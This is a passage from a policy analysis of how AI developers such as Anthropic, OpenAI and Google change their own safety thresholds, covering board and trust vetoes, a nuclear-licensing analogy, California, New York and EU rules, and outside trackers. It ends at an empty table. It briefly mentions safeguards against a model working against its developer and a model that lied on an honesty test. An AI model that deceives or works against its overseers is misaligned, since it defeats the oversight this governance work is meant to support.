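| Policy | Who decides on a change | Role of anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: RSP | Board | Management proposes; the Trust is consulted |
| Anthropic: Frontier Safety Roadmap | Not stated | Board and Trust receive it |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group advises; board may reverse |
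| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated | Material updates go to two boards or committees "for oversight" |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | Not stated | Internal governance bodies receive an assessment with each update |
| Microsoft: frontier framework | Not stated | Chief responsible AI officer reviews |
| Magic: policy for its coding models | Board, for a higher danger threshold | Outside advisers give input |

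### A veto that the board can delete

If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar dangers, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But Anthropic only has to consult the Trust about changing the policy that sets this requirement, so it could remove the requirement without the Trust's approval.

If the Trust refused to approve such a report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose removing the Trust from the clause. The board would consult the Trust, which would presumably object, but could approve the edit anyway. Anthropic could publish the new text the same day, and the board could then approve the report alone. There is no sign that Anthropic intends to do this. But the Trust's veto works only if the board chooses to keep it when the two disagree, which is when a veto matters most.

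Anthropic could also avoid the veto without editing anything. It needs the Trust's approval only when the argument about rivals plays "a major role" in the decision. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether it does, and it leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, helps the Trust check what management tells it. The Trust can now request an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report. It also approves the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly on training, tests and safeguards. However, the Trust can't use these powers to commission a review of a proposed new threshold, and the board could remove the powers in the same way it could remove the veto.

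The Trust has a stronger power outside the policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. Directors who removed the Trust's veto would risk losing their seats. But dismissing directors is a drastic response to a few changed words, and the new text might already be in force. Trustees who thought a threshold had become slightly too lax would probably accept the change.

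Anthropic could fix this by adding a rule that requires a body's consent before anyone can remove or narrow its powers under the policy. The same protection would have to cover the rule itself. The company's charter already follows this principle. It allows the Trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the Trust and large majorities of other shareholders agree (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

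### How independent are Anthropic's approvers?

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms. When announcing a later appointment, Anthropic said they do so "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some influence over who joins.

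The trustees may also lack the expertise to judge a technical edit. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees in October 2026, with one seat empty. Their backgrounds are in global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with these backgrounds could judge whether management had given honest reasons for an edit, but they would need technical advisers to judge whether a threshold should use a historical or a hypothetical baseline.

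Two of Anthropic's directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are co-founders. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder held about 240 million shares when Anthropic filed to go public. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and at that price each holding would be worth about $21 billion. If a pause cut the share price by 5%, each co-founder would lose about $1.1 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the loss on the remaining fifth would still be about $210 million. These sums don't show that money drives their decisions, but they are a good reason to want someone without shares to approve a change that avoids a pause.

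Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders therefore can't force the company to drop or keep a costly safety commitment.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can also overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees, who have their own class of voting shares. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, because the arrangement was an experiment. That was a sensible precaution for an untested body, but it means that some of the people the Trust is supposed to check can help to change it. The need to win over employees is a real obstacle, especially if many of them care about the commitment being changed.

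An empty board seat can matter as much as the formal rules. Before the share sale, the Trust elected four of the board's seven directors. According to loops, one of those four resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive normally breaking ties. A policy change proposed by the chief executive could therefore have passed even if all three of the Trust's directors opposed it. Version 3.4, which narrowed the research threshold, took effect during the vacancy. Nothing suggests that the vote was split, but Anthropic doesn't publish how directors voted.

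The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both. Requiring their consent to any weakening change would add little burden and would fix the problem of the empty seat, but the RSP gives the committee no role in changes.

Anthropic's legal form wouldn't prevent the company from weakening a threshold. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Experts told ABC News that this gives the company wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come if the public benefit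 became costly. A board could approve a weaker threshold by arguing that humanity gains if Anthropic stays in the lead, and it would be hard to prove the directors wrong.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI has made some promises about oversight to state officials, which makes those promises harder to withdraw. Before it restructured in October 2025, it reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company and can appoint and remove its directors. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the Foundation.

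Under the agreements, the committee can require safety measures, including stopping a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This partly makes up for the committee's lack of a vote on the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI weakened a threshold, the committee could still block the release of a model that the new threshold permitted. But it would have to act case by case, and the power to stop a release doesn't clearly let it stop training.

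On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two. The agreements also require the company to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes in governance, but they don't require their consent to a new threshold.

The committee is less independent of OpenAI than Anthropic's Trust is of Anthropic. When OpenAI restructured, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. The agreements gave the Foundation a year to have at least two such directors, including the chair. The Foundation also received about 26% of the company. Its directors don't personally own that stake, but a long pause could reduce the money they have to give to charity.

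### How nuclear regulators divide changes

American nuclear plants have a more developed system for deciding which changes need outside approval. To get a licence, a plant's owner has to write a safety analysis report that describes the plant, lists possible accidents and estimates how bad each would be. The owner may later want to change anything from a pump to a written procedure, and asking the government about every change would be unworkable.

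The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.59, in the form it adopted in 1999, lets the owner make many of these changes alone. The owner needs the Commission's permission first, in the form of a licence amendment, if the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight tests:

1. An accident that the report covers becomes more than minimally more frequent.
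2. Equipment important to safety becomes more than minimally more likely to malfunction.
3. An accident that the report covers would have more than minimally worse consequences.
4. A malfunction of safety equipment would have more than minimally worse consequences.
5. The change could cause a type of accident that the report doesn't cover.
6. The change could cause safety equipment to malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover.
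7. The plant would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the pressure the containment building can withstand.
8. The owner would depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to show the plant is safe.

As an exception to the last test, an owner may adjust a method if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, and may switch to another method if the Commission has approved it for that purpose. Without this test, an owner could make a riskier design look safe by choosing a less cautious calculation. An AI developer can similarly make a model look safer by choosing an easier test for a dangerous ability.

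If the owner concludes that a change meets none of the tests, it must record its reasons in writing. It must also send the Commission a summary at least every two years.

### Applying the tests to an AI policy

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models with a promise to test models using the level of access attackers would likely have. The table rewords the eight nuclear tests to fit an AI policy and applies them to this change.

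| Test for an AI policy | Does OpenAI's edit meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. A catastrophe that the policy covers becomes more likely | Unclear; it does if the new testing misses a dangerous model |
| 2. A safeguard becomes more likely to fail | No; the edit changes testing, not safeguards |
| 3. A catastrophe that the policy covers would do more harm | Probably not |
| 4. The failure of a safeguard would do more harm | Possibly; a thief could fine-tune a stolen model whose full abilities nobody had measured |
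| 5. A new type of catastrophe becomes possible | No |
| 6. A safeguard could fail with a result that nobody had considered | No; the earlier policy already considered fine-tuning |
| 7. The developer changes a capability threshold | No, though OpenAI changed some thresholds in the same revision |
| 8. The developer departs from its method of testing | Yes, unless the new results are essentially the same or more cautious |

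The last test alone would have required OpenAI to get permission, without anyone having to settle the harder question of whether the edit made a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI could have avoided this requirement by testing several models with both the old and new methods and showing that the new one was at least as cautious. That evidence would also have helped answer Steven Adler's complaint about the edit.

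The seventh test would cover every edit to a capability threshold, including Anthropic's narrower research threshold of July 2026. It would also cover edits that make a threshold stricter, so an AI version of the test should exempt those.

The nuclear rule has two weaknesses that an AI version could inherit. The first is that the plant's owner applies the tests. In 2010 and 2011, the owner of the San Onofre plant in California installed new steam generators after concluding that most of the design changes didn't need approval. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the plant closed for good the next year. The Commission's inspector general later reported that Commission inspectors had missed weaknesses in the owner's reasoning. A full review might not have found the design flaw. Still, someone other than the developer should check at least a sample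 of the changes the developer says need no approval.

Small changes can also add up. Under *NEI 96-07*, industry guidance that the Commission endorsed in 2000, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the legal limit. The guidance also sets a separate ceiling, which this example ignores. Suppose the estimated dose is 5 and the limit is 25, which leaves a margin of 20. One change may add 2, the next may add a tenth of the remaining 18, and so on. After *n* such changes the margin is

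20 × 0.9ⁿ

and after seven it is about 9.6. The owner would have used up more than half the margin without needing permission. An AI developer should therefore have to compare each edit with the last version that an outsider approved, not with the last version it wrote itself.

An AI version of the rule also needs someone to take the Commission's place. For now, Anthropic could give the job to the Trust and let it appoint technical reviewers. OpenAI could give it to the Safety and Security Committee, with most members from outside the company's board. Several developers agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors, who could also do the job if the developers gave them the power to refuse a change.

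### Objections to outside approval

Outside approval could make mistakes slower to correct. A nuclear licence amendment can take a year, far longer than OpenAI took to release Astra after its first warning. The approver should therefore have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and should review only changes that meet one of the tests. The Commission loosened its own rule in 1999 because the old wording could require permission for even a tiny increase in risk.

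An approver with no financial stake might also be too cautious, because it loses nothing if it refuses a reasonable change. It should have to publish its reasons for refusing. The board could be allowed to override a refusal by a unanimous vote, after publishing its own reasons and waiting another month. The approver could then only delay, publicly, a change that the whole board supported, but that is still more power than Anthropic's Trust has now.

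Captured reviewers are a more serious problem. An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to see unreleased models, and a trustee hears mostly from the people whose proposals the Trust is judging. Anthropic already has useful rules for the reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Reviewers also shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The same rules could apply to anyone who approves policy changes.

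Publishing each decision would only partly help outsiders detect whether the developer has captured the approver. If an approver never refuses a change, it may be too friendly to the developer, or the developer may have stopped proposing changes it expected to be refused.

Anthropic notes that there are not yet any well-established organisations or procedures for the kind of outside review it wants. GovAI replies that developers could help to create them, since committing to work with such organisations would show that there was demand.

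Finally, developers may promise less if they need permission to take a promise back. Karnofsky's regret about how ambitious the first RSP was suggests they would. One answer is to give promises an end date and require outside approval only for weakening them before that date. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic could have promised to pause if it lacked the required safeguards for any model it began training before the end of 2025. It could then have let the promise expire without breaking its word, and critics would have had more than a year to argue for an extension.

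Some developers would still promise less. Outsiders would lose little protection if management could have cancelled the missing promises at any time. But they would lose a public statement of what the developer considers too dangerous, which is useful even when it isn't binding.

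## What does the law require when a developer revises its safety policy?

The law doesn't give anyone outside a developer the power to stop the developer from weakening a threshold. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have rules on how developers revise their safety policies, but a developer can make a change first and disclose it afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their pause commitments in voluntary policies, separate from the documents they publish to comply with these rules.

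### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. These are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the process for updating the framework.

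The developer still chooses the thresholds. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer could therefore replace a strong framework with a weak one without breaking the law.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. It would be hard to call a lower threshold immaterial, but easier to call a new test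 or a narrower definition immaterial. Anthropic, for example, called its May 2025 exclusion of insiders a "minor revision".

The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so the law does not require advance notice. Anthropic's own policy is slightly stricter, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

The law's wording doesn't settle which version of its framework a developer must follow during the delay, when for up to 30 days the text on its website may not be the text it is using. If the developer released a model that the new text allows but the published text forbids, it could argue that it complied with the framework as modified. The state could answer that the duty is to follow the framework the public can read. The state's reading better fits the purpose of a transparency law.

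SB 53 also bars a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its framework. No frontier developer, large or small, may make such a statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Because this second ban isn't limited to the framework, it could cover a blog post or a changelog. If a developer announced that an edit merely clarified a threshold, while its staff knew that the edit allowed a release they would otherwise have blocked, the announcement could be illegal even though the edit was legal. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

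The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies when a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, or fails to follow its framework. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that this does little to deter companies as large as Anthropic, whose revenue Gallagher put at nearly $20 billion a year in spring 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

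Employees may learn of a change that a developer doesn't publish, even if outsiders never do. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. These rules may do more than the fine to expose an unannounced change.

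### New York's version

New York has copied most of this. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

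The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains the same 30-day rule and bans on misleading statements. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act doesn't let private citizens sue, and it has no whistleblower protections like California's.

New York's main addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its thresholds. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks as well, but the act gives it no power to reject a framework.

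### The EU's code of practice

The EU requires a better record. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Developers who decline to sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

A signatory must add a changelog to every update of its framework, even one it considers immaterial. The changelog must describe "how and why" the framework changed and include a version number and a date. The signatory must also give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. Under the code, an update is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the AI Office learns of a decision after the company has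 made it.

Signatories must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework or their compliance with it is no longer adequate. A serious incident can be such a reason, and the July 2026 breach at OpenAI looks like one. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework since the previous assessment and the reasons for them. It must also consider how the company expects to develop its models over the next year.

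The code also covers some changes that don't alter the framework's wording. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model, including its test methods and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If it later updates the report, it must attach a changelog. A developer that kept its threshold but switched to an easier test would have to show the AI Office the new test, but would have to explain the switch only if it was updating an existing report.

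The public may see much less than the AI Office. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Two duties in the code limit how far a developer can weaken its framework. First, the developer must define measurable tiers for each of the main risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. This partly restores Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level in advance, which the company said in March 2025 it had dropped. Second, the developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A developer can't remove this pause commitment by editing its framework. But it writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so it can weaken the commitment by changing them, provided it justifies the new criteria and includes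 a safety margin.

### Could a regulator refuse a weaker threshold?

None of these rules gives a regulator a veto over a revision. Suppose a board approves a weaker threshold on Monday 1 March 2027, effective immediately, and the company releases a model under it on 15 March. The company must send the AI Office the new text by 8 March, but Californians and New Yorkers may not see the text until 31 March, 16 days after the release. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, so careful readers might notice the new threshold earlier.

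| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Ten subjects; developer chooses its thresholds | The same ten subjects, "in detail" | Measurable risk tiers; proceed only if risk is acceptable |
| Notice | Public, within 30 days of a material change | Same | AI Office, within five business days of company approval |
| Record | New text and justification | Same | Changelog with reasons, version number and date for every update |
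| Outside approval | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has the most power to respond after a developer revises its policy. From 2 August 2026 it can request information, seek access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It doesn't have to accept the revised criteria, because following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. It can't restore the old threshold, but it can fine a developer for releasing a model under the new one. The maximum fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million.

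Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that California was right not to prescribe more, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a good argument against having regulators write thresholds, but a weaker one against having them review companies' changes to their own thresholds. A reviewer could compare the old and new texts and judge the reasons for the change without having to design a standard.

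### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so ambiguous wording can become a legal problem. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it had rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleges that the release violated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The dispute is over a passage that requires safeguards against misalignment, in case the model works against its developer. The Midas Project reads the passage as applying to any model rated High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with that rating. But on page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

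OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Their view has some support, since Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman had each read the passage that way in 2025, before the dispute.

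OpenAI's reading would also make the duty very hard to trigger. If the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can test reliably, a developer can always say that it hasn't found that ability. The duty would work under this reading only if the developer had to apply the safeguards until it could show that the ability was absent.

The complaint doesn't appear to have led to any official finding. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release. In February, the Preparedness Framework was the document most likely to count as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so a proven breach could have led to a fine. Three months later, OpenAI made another document its SB 53 framework.

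### Which document contains the promise to pause?

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. When OpenAI announced the document in May 2026, it said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

Anthropic had made a similar division just before SB 53 took effect, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, that document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic calls the RSP its "voluntary framework" and says it deals with SB 53's legal definitions separately.

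Both companies' pause commitments are in the voluntary documents. Anthropic's remaining duties to delay are in an appendix to the RSP, and OpenAI's halt at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework. The highest cyberattack tier in OpenAI's legal document almost exactly matches the Critical definition, but the document doesn't require OpenAI to halt development at that tier. It allows development to continue if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, it bars deployment until OpenAI adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", but doesn't specify what happens to development.

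If OpenAI deleted the Critical halt, it could therefore argue that it hadn't modified its SB 53 framework and didn't have to publish a justification. Anthropic could have made the same argument in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment, though it published its reasons anyway.

California's attorney general could reply that a company can't take a safety policy outside SB 53 by naming another document as its legal framework. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP and the Preparedness Framework both fit that description. OpenAI also writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

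The companies' position is probably stronger under the law's current wording. The law requires a developer to publish one framework and penalises it for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", in the singular. The voluntary policies also use different definitions from the law's. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's policy is about larger dangers, such as threats to human existence. The bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should still apply to both kinds of document.

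Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal document has some advantages for safety. If every promise carried a legal penalty, developers would probably promise less. A voluntary policy can also cover more models. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the computing-power threshold that determines which models the law covers. But people who hear that California requires AI companies to follow their safety policies may assume this includes promises to pause. Legislators could reduce this problem by extending the 30-day rule to every published commitment on catastrophic risk, while still fining companies only for breaking the legal document. Developers would then have to explain why they had weakened a pause commitment, but wouldn't risk a fine for making an ambitious one.

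### The White House accord

State laws such as SB 53 may not last, because federal law can override them. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose a federal duty to publish safety frameworks.

The White House has instead relied on voluntary commitments, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

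Those standards will probably determine whether the auditors examine changes to safety policies. The accord is not a law, so withdrawing from it would not itself be illegal, but a company that falsely said it was following the accord could face a claim of deception.

### Consumer and securities law

The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers about something likely to affect their choices. In 2004 it applied this power to changed promises in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then began renting it out. It later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected.

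The Commission would have a harder case against a developer that dropped a pause commitment. Gateway's customers had given the company their information under the old promise, whereas a pause commitment mostly protects people who aren't customers. The Commission would have to show that the commitment mattered to buyers. Its case would be stronger if the developer had used the commitment to sell its models, and strongest if the developer kept advertising the commitment after dropping it. A developer that announces the change clearly is unlikely to have deceived anyone about it.

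Securities law protects investors from misleading statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. An unannounced policy change is therefore most likely to cause legal trouble if the company has described the old policy to investors.

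Anthropic has discussed its thresholds with investors, for example in its amended prospectus of November 2026. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for an important misstatement in its registration statement even if it didn't mean to mislead, so Anthropic had a strong reason to keep that information accurate. But investors may not object to a weaker pause commitment. If it makes delays less likely and the share price rises, they have no loss to sue over.

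Listed companies already face stricter rules on other kinds of revision. If a company amends its code of ethics for top officers, or waives it for one of them, it must disclose this within four business days. Knowingly ignoring a serious breach can count as a waiver. Gallagher suggests accounting as a model for AI, because an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. A listed company that chooses to change an accounting method needs a letter from its auditor on whether the new method is preferable, and it normally has to recalculate earlier years' results. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to apply a revised threshold to its earlier models and publish any results that changed.

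## Who tracks revisions from outside, and what have they found?

No regulator checks revisions before they take effect, so the people who notice when a developer weakens a commitment are mostly outsiders. Most of them work for small nonprofits or on their own. Some compare a policy's old and new wording, and others grade companies on their overall safety practices. Grades get more publicity, but comparing the wording is much better for finding a changed clause.

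### Comparing texts and grading companies

The Midas Project's website Watchtower records changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. Some of the alleged breaches involve no edit to the policy. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Software that compares versions of a policy would have missed this, because someone had to compare the policy's limit with the model's score.

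Watchtower's staff also question companies directly. In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's policy calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later said Google had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on it. That inference may be wrong, but Google might never have mentioned the further tests if the Midas Project hadn't asked.

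The Midas Project's Seoul tracker grades the policies that companies promised at the 2024 summit. The group announced the first results for sixteen companies on 19 February 2025, just after the deadline, and concluded that companies had fallen short (The Midas Project, 2025). A tracker that starts from a list of promises can show that a policy is missing, which comparing versions of a policy can't.

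METR lists published policies and the signatories that haven't published one, and warns that listing a policy doesn't mean endorsing it. It also publishes a comparison that quotes companies' clauses side by side under nine headings. Each edition covers many companies at one date and doesn't compare versions of a company's policy, but it preserves wording that a company may later drop. For example, the December 2025 edition quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

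Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies, by himself. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described it as unincorporated and unfunded. He later rebuilt it, but wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

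His text comparisons revealed more about revisions than the scorecard did. He posted *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* on 15 October 2024, the day Anthropic published version 2.0. The post quotes the old and new rules on policy changes one after the other, including the broader competitor clause that Anthropic's changelog left out.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates how well companies' policies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Even careful readers comparing both texts can disagree about whether an edit strengthens or weakens a policy. One of SaferAI's staff criticised version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP for replacing precise thresholds with vague descriptions. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman responded point by point. He agreed that the AI research threshold was much higher and the standard for release weaker, but not that the security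 standard was weaker. He also thought the old policy had never been as precise as SaferAI suggested.

The most elaborate grading exercise is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators, partly through a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

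That finding got press coverage, including in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the grades barely reflect such changes. Anthropic received a C+ overall in both winter 2025 and July 2026, though it had dropped its unilateral pause commitment in between and the index included a recommendation to reverse that decision. The overall score is an average of six areas, only one of which covers safety frameworks. Lowering Anthropic's grade in that area by a whole letter would have reduced its overall score by a sixth of a point, about half the usual gap between adjacent grades.

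| Tracker | Method | Compares versions of one policy? | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project: Watchtower | Records changes and alleged breaches | Yes | Active in spring 2026 |
| Midas Project: Seoul tracker | Grades policies promised at Seoul | No | First results in February 2025; current state unclear |
| METR: list and comparison | Quotes companies' clauses side by side | No | Comparison updated December 2025 |
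| AI Lab Watch | Scores companies | Only in its author's posts | Stopped September 2025 |
| SaferAI: ratings | Rates policies | No | Updated July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute: index | Expert panel grades companies | No | Twice a year, most recently July 2026 |

### How automated tracking works

A program can watch far more documents than a person can. It typically works in five steps:

1. It downloads a web page at set times.
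2. It stores a copy with the date and time.
3. It computes a hash of the text, the short code that changes if even one character does.
4. It compares the hash with the previous one. If they match, it stops. If they differ, it compares the two copies sentence by sentence.
5. It describes the difference and rates its importance, with or without a person's help.

The hash saves work in the fourth step, but it does not show how large a change is, because a new comma and a new threshold both produce a completely different code.

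The commercial service behind ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks the policies of 59 AI platforms in this way. Its records of OpenAI's pages show how well the method works and where it fails.

ConductAtlas (2026) stored copies of the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 18 and 21 July 2026. The hashes of the two copies differed, and the comparison found one changed sentence out of eight. The changed text was actually a list of suggested articles, to which OpenAI had added a new one. ConductAtlas correctly rated the change as low severity, but wrongly reported that the new article had replaced one about teenagers' access to AI. The stored copies show that the article about teenagers was still listed and that one about a bug bounty for biological risks had dropped off. This mistake was harmless, but it would be harmful to summarize a changed threshold incorrectly.

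Another ConductAtlas record compares OpenAI's general safety page on 2 June and 19 August. It lists three added sentences, all of them the message "Your browser does not support the video tag". The page had also lost a link to the April 2025 update of the Preparedness Framework and gained a link to OpenAI's post of 18 August. In that post, as Axios reported the same day, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. ConductAtlas rated this change as low severity too. That was fair for the page itself, but a subscriber who ignored low-severity alerts would have missed the announcement. In a third record, from May, ConductAtlas found new descriptions on the same page but no material change to OpenAI's commitments.

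False alarms like these are a problem because few edits weaken a commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tracker finds 205 edits in a year and five of them weaken a commitment. Its severity rating correctly flags four of the five, but also flags a tenth of the 200 harmless edits. The subscriber gets 24 serious alerts, and only one in six is real. After a few months, many people would stop reading them.

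Missing a real change is worse than reporting a false one, and the tracker could do that too. OpenAI's framework is far longer than eight sentences, so the tracker was monitoring the page around the document rather than the document itself. Developers commonly publish their policies as PDF files linked from a page. If a developer replaced the file but kept the same address, the page's hash would stay the same and the tracker would report no change.

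A tracker can fix much of this by also downloading each linked policy, and by removing menus and suggested articles before it computes the hash. For a PDF, it should hash the file and its text separately, because saving the same text again can change the file's hash but not the text's.

Frequent checking takes little effort. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has checked the terms of twelve AI services twice a day since November 2025. It follows companies' rules for users, not their pause commitments, but the same method would work for both. Most of the effort goes into having someone who understands the policy read each change.

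### How long it took outsiders to notice

The table lists some past changes and the person or outlet that drew attention to each.

| Change | Date of change | Who drew attention to it | Delay | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
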